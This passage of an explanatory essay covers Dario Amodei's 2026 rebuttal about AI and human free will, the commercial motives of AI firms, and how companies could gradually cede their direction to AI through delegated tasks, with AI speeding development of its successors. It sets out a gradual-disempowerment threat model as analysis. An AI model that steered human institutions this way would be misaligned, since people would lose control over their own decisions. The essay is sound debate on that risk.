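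Amodei replied on the day Mills's report appeared that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes AI governing society, but thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases for AI to complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that Amodei would consider slowing or stopping some uses of AI to limit job losses, or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI by itself. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him.

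The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nobody in the dispute defended letting AI govern, and all of these companies sell AI that does people's work. They also have commercial reasons to sound reassuring, since the public is increasingly hostile to AI and Anthropic had sold shares to the public a week before. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks.

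His distinction is easiest to apply to a government. A parliament can let AI draft a bill and still vote on it. A company has no such clear line. Setting a price is a task, and so is choosing a supplier, rejecting a job applicant or dividing a budget between departments. Together these decisions determine much of what a company pursues in practice. A company could hand each of them to AI for a good reason and end up handing over most of its direction, without anyone proposing that AI should govern it. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this process, which a promise never to let AI govern society doesn't address.

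Amodei's willingness to limit AI's part in building its successors comes closer to an answer, but a company that sets such limits alone may lose ground to its rivals. His own company, Anthropic, has already automated much of that work. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its codebase in September and is speeding up development of the next model.
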